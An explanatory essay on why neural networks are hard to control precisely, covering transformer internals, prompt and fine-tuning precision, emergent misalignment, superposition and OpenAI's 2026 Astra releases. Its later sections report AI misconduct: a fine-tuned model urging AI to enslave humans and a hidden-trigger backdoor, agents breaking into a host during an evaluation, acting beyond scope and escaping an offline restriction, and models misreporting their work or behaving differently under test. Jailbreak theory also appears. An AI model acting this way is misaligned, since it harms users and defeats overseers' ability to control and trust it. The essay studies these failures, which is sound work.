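# Why neural networks are hard to control precisely, and what built-in controls would require

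## What is a black-box network, and what would count as precise control of it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function and a procedure for adjusting the weights, then run the procedure on data until the outputs are good enough. The large language models behind chatbots and coding agents are neural networks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind their systems' abilities.

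Even a simple request can be awkward to carry out in a black-box network. Suppose the operator of a health website wants its chatbot never to give medical doses. In most software, a programmer would find and change the part that produces doses. Nobody built such a part into a language model, so the operator has to change the behaviour indirectly, by rewording instructions, training the model further, or altering internal numbers that people at best partly understand.

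### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The answer, including any dose in it, is therefore produced one token at a time.

Most large language models are transformers, and much research on their internals uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, which becomes the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer in turn computes something from the stream and adds the result back into it. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96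 layers. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how each attention head computes how much information to take from each position so far, combines it in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In the text "The child weighs 20 kg. The right dose is", this is how "20 kg" can affect what comes after "is". The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), handles each token separately. It passes the token's stream through many neurons, units that each compute a weighted sum and apply a fixed nonlinear function to it. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input, while the network's weights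 stay the same once training ends.

At the end, the model compares the last token's final stream, $x$, with a column of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the score, or logit, of token $t$ in a one-layer model as $L_t = x^{T} W_{U[:,t]}$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix that holds those columns. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_t = e^{L_t} / \sum_s e^{L_s}$. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, which will matter when we consider what "never" means.

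### How training sets the weights

Pretraining starts from random weights and a vast collection of text. The model computes probabilities for the next token of a passage, and the training software calculates a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The software then works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \partial \ell / \partial w$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ the size of the step. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) points out that every such pass has to compute a derivative for every weight in the network. The procedure never assigns topics to weights, so a passage about ibuprofen can move weights that the model also uses to write recipes and sonnets.

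Fine-tuning continues training from there on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which the reply is a polite refusal to name a dose. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs instead of learning from example answers. A scoring rule gives each output a reward, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. When the reward comes from people's judgements of which answer is better, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

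*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) describes training a Llama model with 8 billion weights to rewrite texts as requested. The reward was the negative of the distance between the text requested and the text produced. The training used LoRA, a common method that saves computation by training a small correction to the weight matrices and leaving the originals unchanged. The reward defines the desired outcome, but the people running the training do not choose where inside the network the change occurs. That depends on the derivatives computed during training.

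### In what sense the box is black

A researcher with a copy of a model can print every weight, and every activation for any input, but the model is still a black box because nobody understands these numbers well enough to predict or set its behaviour. In an older sense, a *black box* is a device whose inside is hidden from view, as a model is from a customer who uses it over the internet. Publishing the weights solves only the second problem. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) accordingly treats openness (the release of parameters and code) as a separate axis from mechanistic interpretability (the analysis of a model's computations in terms of processes, algorithms or circuits).

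One reason a complete printout explains so little is mathematical. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating all the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream would change the individual numbers in the stream but leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. The 512th number in the stream, for example, may therefore have no meaning of its own. Neurons can't be rotated this way, but they are still hard to read because each one in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others and, according to OpenAI, most seem to perform many distinct functions. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions to hold them. A network may also use a method that no person would guess. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People do this with simple carrying, but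 the network used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only in retrospect.

### What a handle is

In an ordinary program, by contrast, programmers can include a variable specifically to control a behaviour. For example, the drone autopilot software PX4 has a parameter, MC_SLOW_DEF_HVEL, that sets the maximum horizontal speed in a cautious flight mode. PX4's *Position Slow Mode (Multicopter)* gives its default as 3 metres per second. An engineer can find the parameter by name, change it to 2, fly the drone and measure the result.

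A handle, then, is a part of a system that someone can set in order to change one known behaviour in a known way. Philosophers of causation use the word too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that treat causes as handles for manipulating effects. It describes a clean or "surgical" intervention as one that changes the effect, if at all, only through the variable that was set. The drone's speed limit meets this demanding standard only within its own flight mode. In the normal flight mode a different parameter applies, MPC_VEL_MANUAL, with a default of 10 metres per second, so the lower limit no longer applies once a pilot switches to that mode. But the engineer can see both parameters in the same table and can set both.

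A model that learns from data can still have parts that a person can adjust precisely. A decision tree, for example, sorts each case through a series of simple questions. Seet and colleagues describe how a person can trace every decision from root to leaf, with a clear threshold or category at each step. Someone who thinks a threshold is wrong can change it, and the change affects only the cases that reach that question. But trees do poorly on images and language, where the data are very large and the relevant features are hard to define in advance. Neural networks took over in those areas.

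### Five tests, applied to one request

Suppose an operator wants a model never to give medical doses, and tries to control it with a sentence in the prompt, a round of fine-tuning or an adjustment to the activations. To judge whether this works, the operator needs a rule that marks each answer as containing a dose or not. Control theory calls this rule a readout. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers at Apple and two universities, applies control theory to generative models and provides useful starting definitions. The paper criticizes existing methods because they simply assume the model is controllable.

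The most basic test is reach, which is whether the control can produce the wanted behaviour at all. For a conversation that starts from a prompt $x_0$, Cheng and colleagues define the reachable set as every output value that some sequence of control inputs $u_0, \ldots, u_{t-1}$ can produce by turn $t$. The operator's control fails this test if a user asks how much ibuprofen to take and the answer still contains a number of milligrams under every wording the operator tries. Strictly guaranteeing that the answer never contains one would require a probability of zero, but softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Something outside the network would have to remove tokens from the list of candidates.

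Calibration means that the behavior changes by the amount the operator intends. Suppose the operator later relaxes the ban slightly, so that the chatbot may quote the dose range printed on a package but may not calculate a dose for a particular person. With a badly calibrated control, the operator can't make such a small change. The chatbot either still refuses to quote any dose or starts calculating doses for infants.

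Specificity is the requirement that control change only the targeted behaviour and leave everything else as it was. An attempt to stop a chatbot from giving drug doses fails this requirement if the chatbot also stops advising people to call a poison centre after an overdose, or starts declining questions about how much flour goes into a loaf.

Chang and colleagues measure these last two kinds of error separately, because a single score for following the instruction would not distinguish them. They place a text in a space with one axis per attribute, each scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.3 for formality, and a user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 with nothing else changed. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so the shortfall is 0.1 and the miscalibration is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25.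 Formality also rose by 0.3, and dividing that by the total distance moved (about 0.42) gives a side-effect score of 0.71.

A control is robust if its setting still holds in new situations. For example, the ban may work in English and in short chats, but the model may give doses in milligrams again when someone writes in Welsh or asks about a sick dog at the end of a very long conversation. In a related condition, Cheng and colleagues call a system controllable on a set of outputs if every starting prompt can reach all of them. That condition allows a different control input for each starting prompt, whereas the operator needs one setting, chosen once, that works for every prompt, which is much harder to achieve.

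Testing can only partly support a claim of robustness. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with $N$ possible outcomes, a tester needs at most $m = \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$ samples, rounded up, to be confident at level $1-\delta$ of having seen every outcome whose probability is at least $p$. With two outcomes, dose and no dose, and 95% confidence, 368 answers without a dose are enough to conclude that doses appear less than 1% of the time. Concluding that they appear less than once in a million answers takes about 3.7 million samples. The guarantee covers only messages drawn in the same way as the tester's, and people who want a dose will choose their messages differently. Sharkey and colleagues note more generally that no finite set of behavioural evaluations fully captures what a model will do in unforeseen circumstances.

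The last test is that no path to the forbidden result bypasses the control. For example, a user asks for a spreadsheet formula that converts a child's weight into millilitres of syrup. The reply contains no dose and the readout correctly finds none, but a minute later the spreadsheet displays one. The control worked on everything that passed through it, whereas in the Welsh case it stopped working. The two failures can be hard to tell apart from the outside, but they need different repairs, since more training examples in Welsh may fix a weak control but won't remove a bypass.

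### Understanding is one thing, control another

It is natural to suppose that a person who could read a network could also set it. The two come apart in both directions.

A barometer predicts storms very well, but moving its needle does nothing to the storm, because atmospheric pressure drives both the needle and the weather. The encyclopedia article on causation uses it as the standard example of a correlation that is no use for control. The same problem can arise in neural networks. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read properties off a model's activations, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. A probe might reliably predict that the output will include a dose, but an operator who overwrote the activations it reads might still get the dose.

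Even a part that does cause the behaviour can be hard to set on its own. The simplest transformer Elhage and colleagues describe has no layers and can only predict each token from the one before, for example "Obama" after "Barack". Its logits form a table that anyone can read, but no weight belongs to a single entry, because each entry is the product of two lists of numbers, in this case one for "Barack" and one for "Obama". Changing the list for "Barack" also changes the scores of other words after "Barack", and changing the list for "Obama" also changes how likely "Obama" is after other words.

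People routinely change networks that they do not understand. Seet and colleagues define controllability as the ability to induce reliable and targeted changes in a model's behaviour from outside, without necessarily understanding the mechanism that produces it. Their examples are RLHF and activation steering, in which an operator adds a chosen list of numbers to the model's activations while it runs. They regard controllability as weaker than full mechanistic interpretability and easier to attain. Both methods clearly change behaviour, but whether the changes are reliable and targeted should be measured rather than assumed from the definition.

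Control engineers have long made a similar distinction between controllability, how far inputs can drive a system's internal state, and observability, how far that state shows in the output. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) applies both ideas to trained networks. It approximates the network as linear around one operating point, then calculates how strongly input changes excite each hidden unit and how strongly that unit influences the output. Because the approximation is local, a result at one input may not hold at another.

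Some recent networks are designed to be both interpretable and controllable from the start. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) sets two separate conditions for internal checkpoints, that they be meaningful to humans and that they be "causally intervenable by construction". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes explaining why a model produced an output from changing how selected concepts affect it.

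Reach, calibration and specificity may not require much understanding of the network, because an operator can turn the control, measure what happens and keep whatever works. Robustness and the absence of a bypass are harder to establish this way, because they are claims about cases that nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues think that predicting a model's behaviour in new scenarios without understanding its internals is difficult and "arguably impossible". They hope that interpretability will one day support the claim that a network contains no mechanism for deliberately behaving in some undesirable way. They say a strong version of that claim would require substantial progress both in breaking networks into parts and in describing those parts.

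## How precisely do prompts and training set behaviour today?

People usually change what a language model does by rewriting the prompt or training the model further. Both methods clearly work to some extent, since companies sell products that rely on them. But this commercial use doesn't show how closely the output matches the request, or what else changes.

### Prompts, measured as controls

The precision of prompts is easier to measure than that of training, because a tester can put a number in the request and compare it with the output. Cheng and colleagues did this with GenCtrl for several small language models and image generators. They treated the user's next message as the control input and measured something countable in the output, such as sentence length.

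A reachable set is defined for one starting prompt, but an operator cares about many. Cheng and colleagues write $\mu(y)$ for the share of starting prompts from which some request can produce the value $y$. The $\alpha$-controllable set contains every value for which $\mu(y) \ge 1-\alpha$. In their example, a user asks for a sentence of some length from 1 to 10, and the conversation can start with nothing, "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey". Suppose exactly three of the four starts can produce each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8, and fewer than three can produce any other length. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the controllable set is then {2, 3, 5, 8}. The three successful starts can differ from length to length, so there may be no single start that can produce all four. An operator who needs the control to work for every user would have to set $\alpha$ to zero, which would remove all four lengths from the set.

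Nobody can try every start, so Cheng and colleagues sample $k$ of them, estimate the reachable set of each, and keep only the values that all of them reach. They prove that

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

starts are enough to keep the error from wrongly included values below $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta_C$, provided the individual reachable sets are right. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and both other numbers at 0.05, that makes 57 starts. If the readout has ten possible values and the tester runs 180 conversations from each start, the whole test takes about 10,000 conversations, for one attribute of one model. The proof needs no knowledge of the model's internals.

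A value counts as reachable even if the request that produced it was for a different value. For example, when prompts named a percentage of colour saturation, the image generators FLUX-s and SDXL could produce the whole range, but the correlation between the requested percentage and the percentage in the picture stayed below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues therefore report calibration, or how closely results match requests, separately from reach, using correlations and the average gap between request and result.

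In the main language experiment, the user asks a model for a story with a target formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scores the story, and the user's next message repeats the target and reports the score, for up to five turns. Few real users give feedback this good. Even with this feedback, none of the three models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, with three to four billion weights each) was fully controllable at $\alpha = 0.1$ without examples. All three leaned towards formal text. When the first message included five examples with their scores, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09, just inside the tolerance of 0.1.

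The models also often overshot the target, even though they had both the target and their last score. Sample conversations suggest that Qwen3-4B got as close as it did by taking the example with the nearest score and changing a word or two. When asked for 25.65% formality, it first answered "wow i'm so tired of this weather", and the 25% example was "Wow I'm so tired". So much of the precision seems to come from whoever chose and scored the examples.

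Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, prompted without examples, the controllable range kept growing with size, while calibration improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. The largest model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 would differ by one third on average, so the model's error was only about a quarter smaller than that of a random answer.

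Success on one task was a poor predictor of success on another. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated on strings of 1 to 10 characters, but it was not fully controllable when the user asked for an odd or even number. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number, but it failed the controllability test because its success depended on how the conversation had started.

Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind on a white background. FLUX-s did best. The number of objects it drew rose reliably with the number requested (correlation above 0.9), but was typically off by three or four (median error 3.52). The object detector that did the counting may account for some of that error. Location was even harder to control, as the generators tended to draw the object in the centre wherever the prompt placed it.

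These models are small, and the trend with size suggests that the far more capable commercial systems of late 2026 would do better on at least some of these tasks. Better wording might also have helped, because the experiments used fixed templates. But the tasks were much simpler than anything a health website needs, and the formality test measured only one attribute, so it could not detect side effects of the kind that Chang and colleagues measure. Although GenCtrl is weak evidence about how well the largest current models would score, it is good evidence that anyone who relies on a prompt should test it on the model and task they are using.

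Even with those models, a prompt tuned for one version may be wrong for the next. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI suggests developers revisit instructions such as "be concise" when they move to GPT-6.2 Astra, its November 2026 model. The previous release, GPT-6 Astra, tended to give detailed, formatted answers, whereas the new model is briefer by default, so the same instruction now applies to answers that are already shorter.

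### What a training step does to everything else

Further training lasts longer than a prompt, since the change stays in the weights whatever the user types. It also changes outputs that nobody had in mind. Suppose $g$ is the list of derivatives of the loss on one training example, so that the training step changes the weights by $-\eta g$. Any other quantity $f$ that depends on the weights then changes by approximately

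$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\, \nabla f \cdot g.$$

If $f$ is the model's tendency to refuse a question about flour, it stays the same only if its gradient is perpendicular to $g$, and nothing in the training example ensures that it is.

A network with two weights can illustrate this. Suppose the tendency to refuse a dose question rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second. For the flour question, the numbers are 2 and −1. Training on the dose example moves the weights in the proportion 3 to 1. A step of (0.3, 0.1) raises dose refusal by 1.0, but also raises flour refusal by 0.5. A step of (0.2, 0.4) would have raised dose refusal by the same amount without changing flour refusal, but nothing in ordinary training favours that step. Engineers can add flour questions to the training data so that the update takes account of them, but they have to think of each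 behaviour they want to protect in this way.

Training on preferences often includes a more general constraint, a penalty for moving away from the original model. The trainer maximises the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new output probabilities have moved from the old ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. Best-of-N, a simple method that draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, comes close to that trade-off in tests on safety and summarisation.

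Even a perfect trade-off would not guarantee specificity, because the divergence combines all changes into one total. Suppose training raises the refusal rate on a dose question from 10% to 99%. This adds at least 2.2 units of divergence. If the rate of some harmful answer to another question rises from 0.1% to 2%, the minimum increase is $0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.001} + 0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.999}$, or about 0.04. A harmful answer can therefore become twenty times as common while barely increasing the penalty.

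### Bad code, and then much else

The best-known case of such a side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* later published a version of the paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or health.

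Betley and colleagues then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included statements that AI should enslave humans, as well as dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. This is a fairer estimate of how often an ordinary user would have encountered the problem. The *Nature* version of the paper reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

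The controls make it hard to attribute the result to general damage from fine-tuning. A model trained on secure code showed no such misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for a class on computer security. The code was equally insecure whether or not the user had asked for it, so the difference must come from the setting, in which an assistant gives people something harmful without telling them. In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when a particular trigger was in the prompt. The resulting model was misaligned about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have passed the model.

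*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, suggests that the damage is less diffuse than it looks. The researchers compared models before and after the bad training using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. A small number of features accounted for much of the shift. The strongest was active on text in the voice of morally dubious characters. Adding it to an aligned model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

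This is encouraging, because engineers can look for and correct a side effect that works through a few features. But they first have to know that something is wrong, and they couldn't have told where to look from the original request, which was to write code of a certain kind.

Later experiments suggest that repair can be difficult. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same effect in Llama-3.3-70B, where fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The researchers then shifted the model's activations towards honesty, along a direction they had extracted before the fine-tuning. Two variants of this method lowered the misaligned rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, undoing at most about half of the increase. On MASK, a test of honesty, the same variants scored 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the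 original model's 56.3%.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examines why narrow fine-tuning harms some answers more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on a question, recorded before the fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, engineers could estimate which behaviours are at risk before they train. They also found moderate to high overlap between the changes in activations on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts, which fits the idea that both draw on shared parts of the model. In the one task where they tried changing the learning schedule, they found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned overall.

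### Rare is not the same as removed

Ideal training with a reward and a divergence penalty makes the new probability of an answer proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. If a bad answer earns 10 points less than a good one and $\lambda$ is 1, its odds relative to the good one fall by a factor of about 22,000, but no finite reward would reduce them to zero.

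In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) prove within their framework that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it is therefore not safe against people who search for such prompts.

The proof assumes that the model's output is a mixture of two sources of text, one that shows the unwanted behaviour and has a small weight $a$, and one that does not. It also assumes that the two sources differ enough in the text they produce for the context to shift the balance between them, and that the prompt can be as long as necessary. Under these assumptions, the required prompt length grows with $\log(1/a)$, so cutting the weight from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles that term.

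A real network may not contain a separate, coherent source of bad behaviour, and the fact that softmax gives every token some probability does not show that it does. The theorem also proves that a prompt exists, but not that anyone could find it in reasonable time, and it doesn't cover limits on prompt length or filters outside the model. Wolf and colleagues cite the jailbreaks of ChatGPT as a large-scale demonstration, but these would also fit a simpler explanation, that the safety training missed some cases. Still, an operator who wants bad behaviour never to happen cannot rely on a low average rate, and the theorem gives a reason to expect trouble from determined users in particular.

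### The release OpenAI held back

Some of the most capable models of 2026 failed even without a user trying hard to make them fail. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. In early September, it had evidence that training could fix the problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its scope 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI described alignment improvements at every stage from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. If the figures are right, this is a large change in the direction the company wanted.

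It was less clear how far the change extended. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, to caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. On OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authority. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than the older model to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation.

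The next version then regressed on the same behaviour. On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." According to Mint, the model had improved on "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task becomes difficult, and OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorised action.

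That sounds a lot like a failure of specificity. OpenAI wanted a model that keeps going when work is hard, and got one that also kept going when it should have stopped. The press accounts don't include a figure for the shortfall, so it can't be compared with the earlier 48% and 0%, and they don't show which part of the training caused it. The decision shows that OpenAI could detect the problem before release, but it evidently had no way to reduce that one behaviour in the finished model quickly enough to keep the October date.

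Around the same time, a different OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got round a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That safeguard is outside the neural network and does not depend on what the network has learned.

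GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major release, quotes the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and, at least by these tests, recovered on scope, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and responded by adjusting the boundary for refusing high-risk requests.

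GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test, so its scores may not reflect its behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse on this behaviour. Models still ranked reasonably similarly in tests and real use. The scores are therefore useful for comparing two models, but less reliable for estimating how often either will misbehave.

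With GPT-6.2, the prompt again sets some of the conditions under which the model stops. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's sample wording tells the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to stop if the scope changes significantly or before doing anything destructive. Developers can adapt this wording to their own work, but the model still has to interpret it. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled the security team's monitoring alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too.

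## Why does ordinary training leave no handles, and is the inside as tangled as claimed?

If GPT-6.1 Astra had contained a part that set how long the model worked before asking for permission, OpenAI could have turned that part down and kept its October release date. The usual explanation for why networks lack such parts is that training scores only a model's outputs. On this account, networks also store more features than they have room for, spread each behaviour over many components, and never divide into the modules that software engineers rely on. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the evidence for this tangle had been misread. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, had co-written one of the papers he was correcting.

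### Many different insides can do the same work

The training loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to tokens. Two networks that always give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if only one of them has a separate part for medical doses.

Training data can determine how well a network performs without determining how it does so, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google brought the term into wide use in 2020, when they trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The classifiers did about equally well on the standard test, but their results differed on altered images, such as blurred ones.

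The rotation of the residual stream that Elhage and colleagues describe gives an exact example. Take a stream of only two numbers, (3, 4), and a neuron that reads it with weights (2, 1). The neuron receives 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Now rotate everything by 45 degrees, so that the layers before write (−0.71, 4.95) into the stream and the neuron reads it with weights (0.71, 2.12). The neuron receives −0.5 + 10.5, which is 10 again. In general, if $R$ is a rotation, every matrix that writes to the stream becomes $R W_{\text{write}}$ and every matrix that reads from it becomes $W_{\text{read}} R^{T}$. Because $R^{T}R$ is the identity,

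$$(W_{\text{read}} R^{T})(R\, W_{\text{write}}) = W_{\text{read}} W_{\text{write}},$$

and the model's outputs stay the same for every input. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, but the rescaling depends on the stream's overall size, which a rotation doesn't change.

Suppose the first number in the original stream recorded whether the text mentions a dose. An operator could erase that information by setting the number to zero, without touching the second number. After the rotation, each number holds a mix of the dose information and what the second number used to record, so setting either one to zero damages both kinds of information. Because the two networks have identical losses, the operator can't rely on training to produce the one that keeps the dose information in a single number.

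Neurons are a partial exception, because each neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own number. Suppose two neurons receive 3 and −2, and the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They output (3, 0). If someone first rotates the inputs by 45 degrees, the neurons receive 3.54 and 0.71. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so rotating back gives (3, −2) instead of (3, 0). An engineer can still reorder the neurons, but that leaves each one intact.

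Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the values inside Llama 3.1 8B that decide whether a verb is singular or plural. They needed about a hundred times fewer values when they searched the neuron activations than when they searched the MLP's output, although only one matrix multiplication separates the two. They suggest that the nonlinearity is the reason. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the weaker claim that nonlinear functions encourage a network to align its meanings with its neurons only to some degree.

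Because the loss doesn't fully determine a network's internals, engineers can change them, sometimes with little harm to performance. Anthropic tried this with an activation function called the softmax linear unit. According to *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit*, it raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60% without hurting performance, though it may have made some other features harder to find. Underspecification explains why nobody can count on training to produce handles, but it doesn't show that trained networks are tangled.

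### More features than dimensions

Superposition would tangle a network's features by giving them overlapping directions. If a network has to represent $n$ features with $m$ numbers, and $n$ is larger than $m$, the features can't all have directions at right angles to each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on toy networks in which packing in extra features this way was efficient as long as the features were sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once.

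The smallest case has three features in a plane. Give them the unit directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right),$$

which are 120 degrees apart, and let the next layer read each feature by taking the dot product of the stream with its direction. Say that $d_1$ stands for medical doses, $d_2$ for recipe quantities and $d_3$ for advice to call a poison centre. Because $d_1 \cdot d_2 = d_1 \cdot d_3 = -0.5$, pushing the stream by 1 along the dose direction raises the dose reading by 1 and lowers each of the others by 0.5. If the next layer ignores negative readings, as ReLU does, this costs the network nothing while only one feature is present.

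An operator who wants fewer doses can push the other way, but the result is worse. Suppose the operator subtracts 1 along $d_1$ on every input, and the input is a sonnet, for which all three readings start at zero. The dose reading falls to −1, which has no effect on the next layer. The readings for recipe quantities and poison advice rise to 0.5 each, and these positive readings do affect it. No other push avoids this problem, because the three directions add up to zero. The three readings therefore always add up to zero too, so lowering one must raise the others by the same total.

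In a large network the overlaps can be much smaller. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per token, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Pushing one feature by 1 would therefore typically change another feature's reading by less than 0.02. But if the model stored 100,000 features in random directions, the squares of those small changes would add up to about 24, compared with 1 for the change the operator wanted. Whether that matters depends on how later layers combine the readings.

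Much of the evidence that real networks do this came from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* cites examples from ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they look, because, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a network can have them without superposition. Suppose two features in a two-neuron layer have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are at right angles, so an operator can change one without affecting the other by adjusting both neurons together. Three features in a plane can't all be at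 right angles, so no choice of coordinates would let the operator change each one separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses, and "hypothesis" seems the right status for it in large language models.

### How many neurons does one behaviour use?

Removing a part that contributes to a behaviour may have little effect. Suppose five separate paths each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the only other plausible answer, which is wrong, has a logit of 4. The right answer then has a probability of 99.8%. If an operator removes one path, the probability falls only to 98.2%, and the operator must remove four before the wrong answer becomes the more likely one. Later layers can add to the difficulty, because they read the altered stream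 and may contribute more in response.

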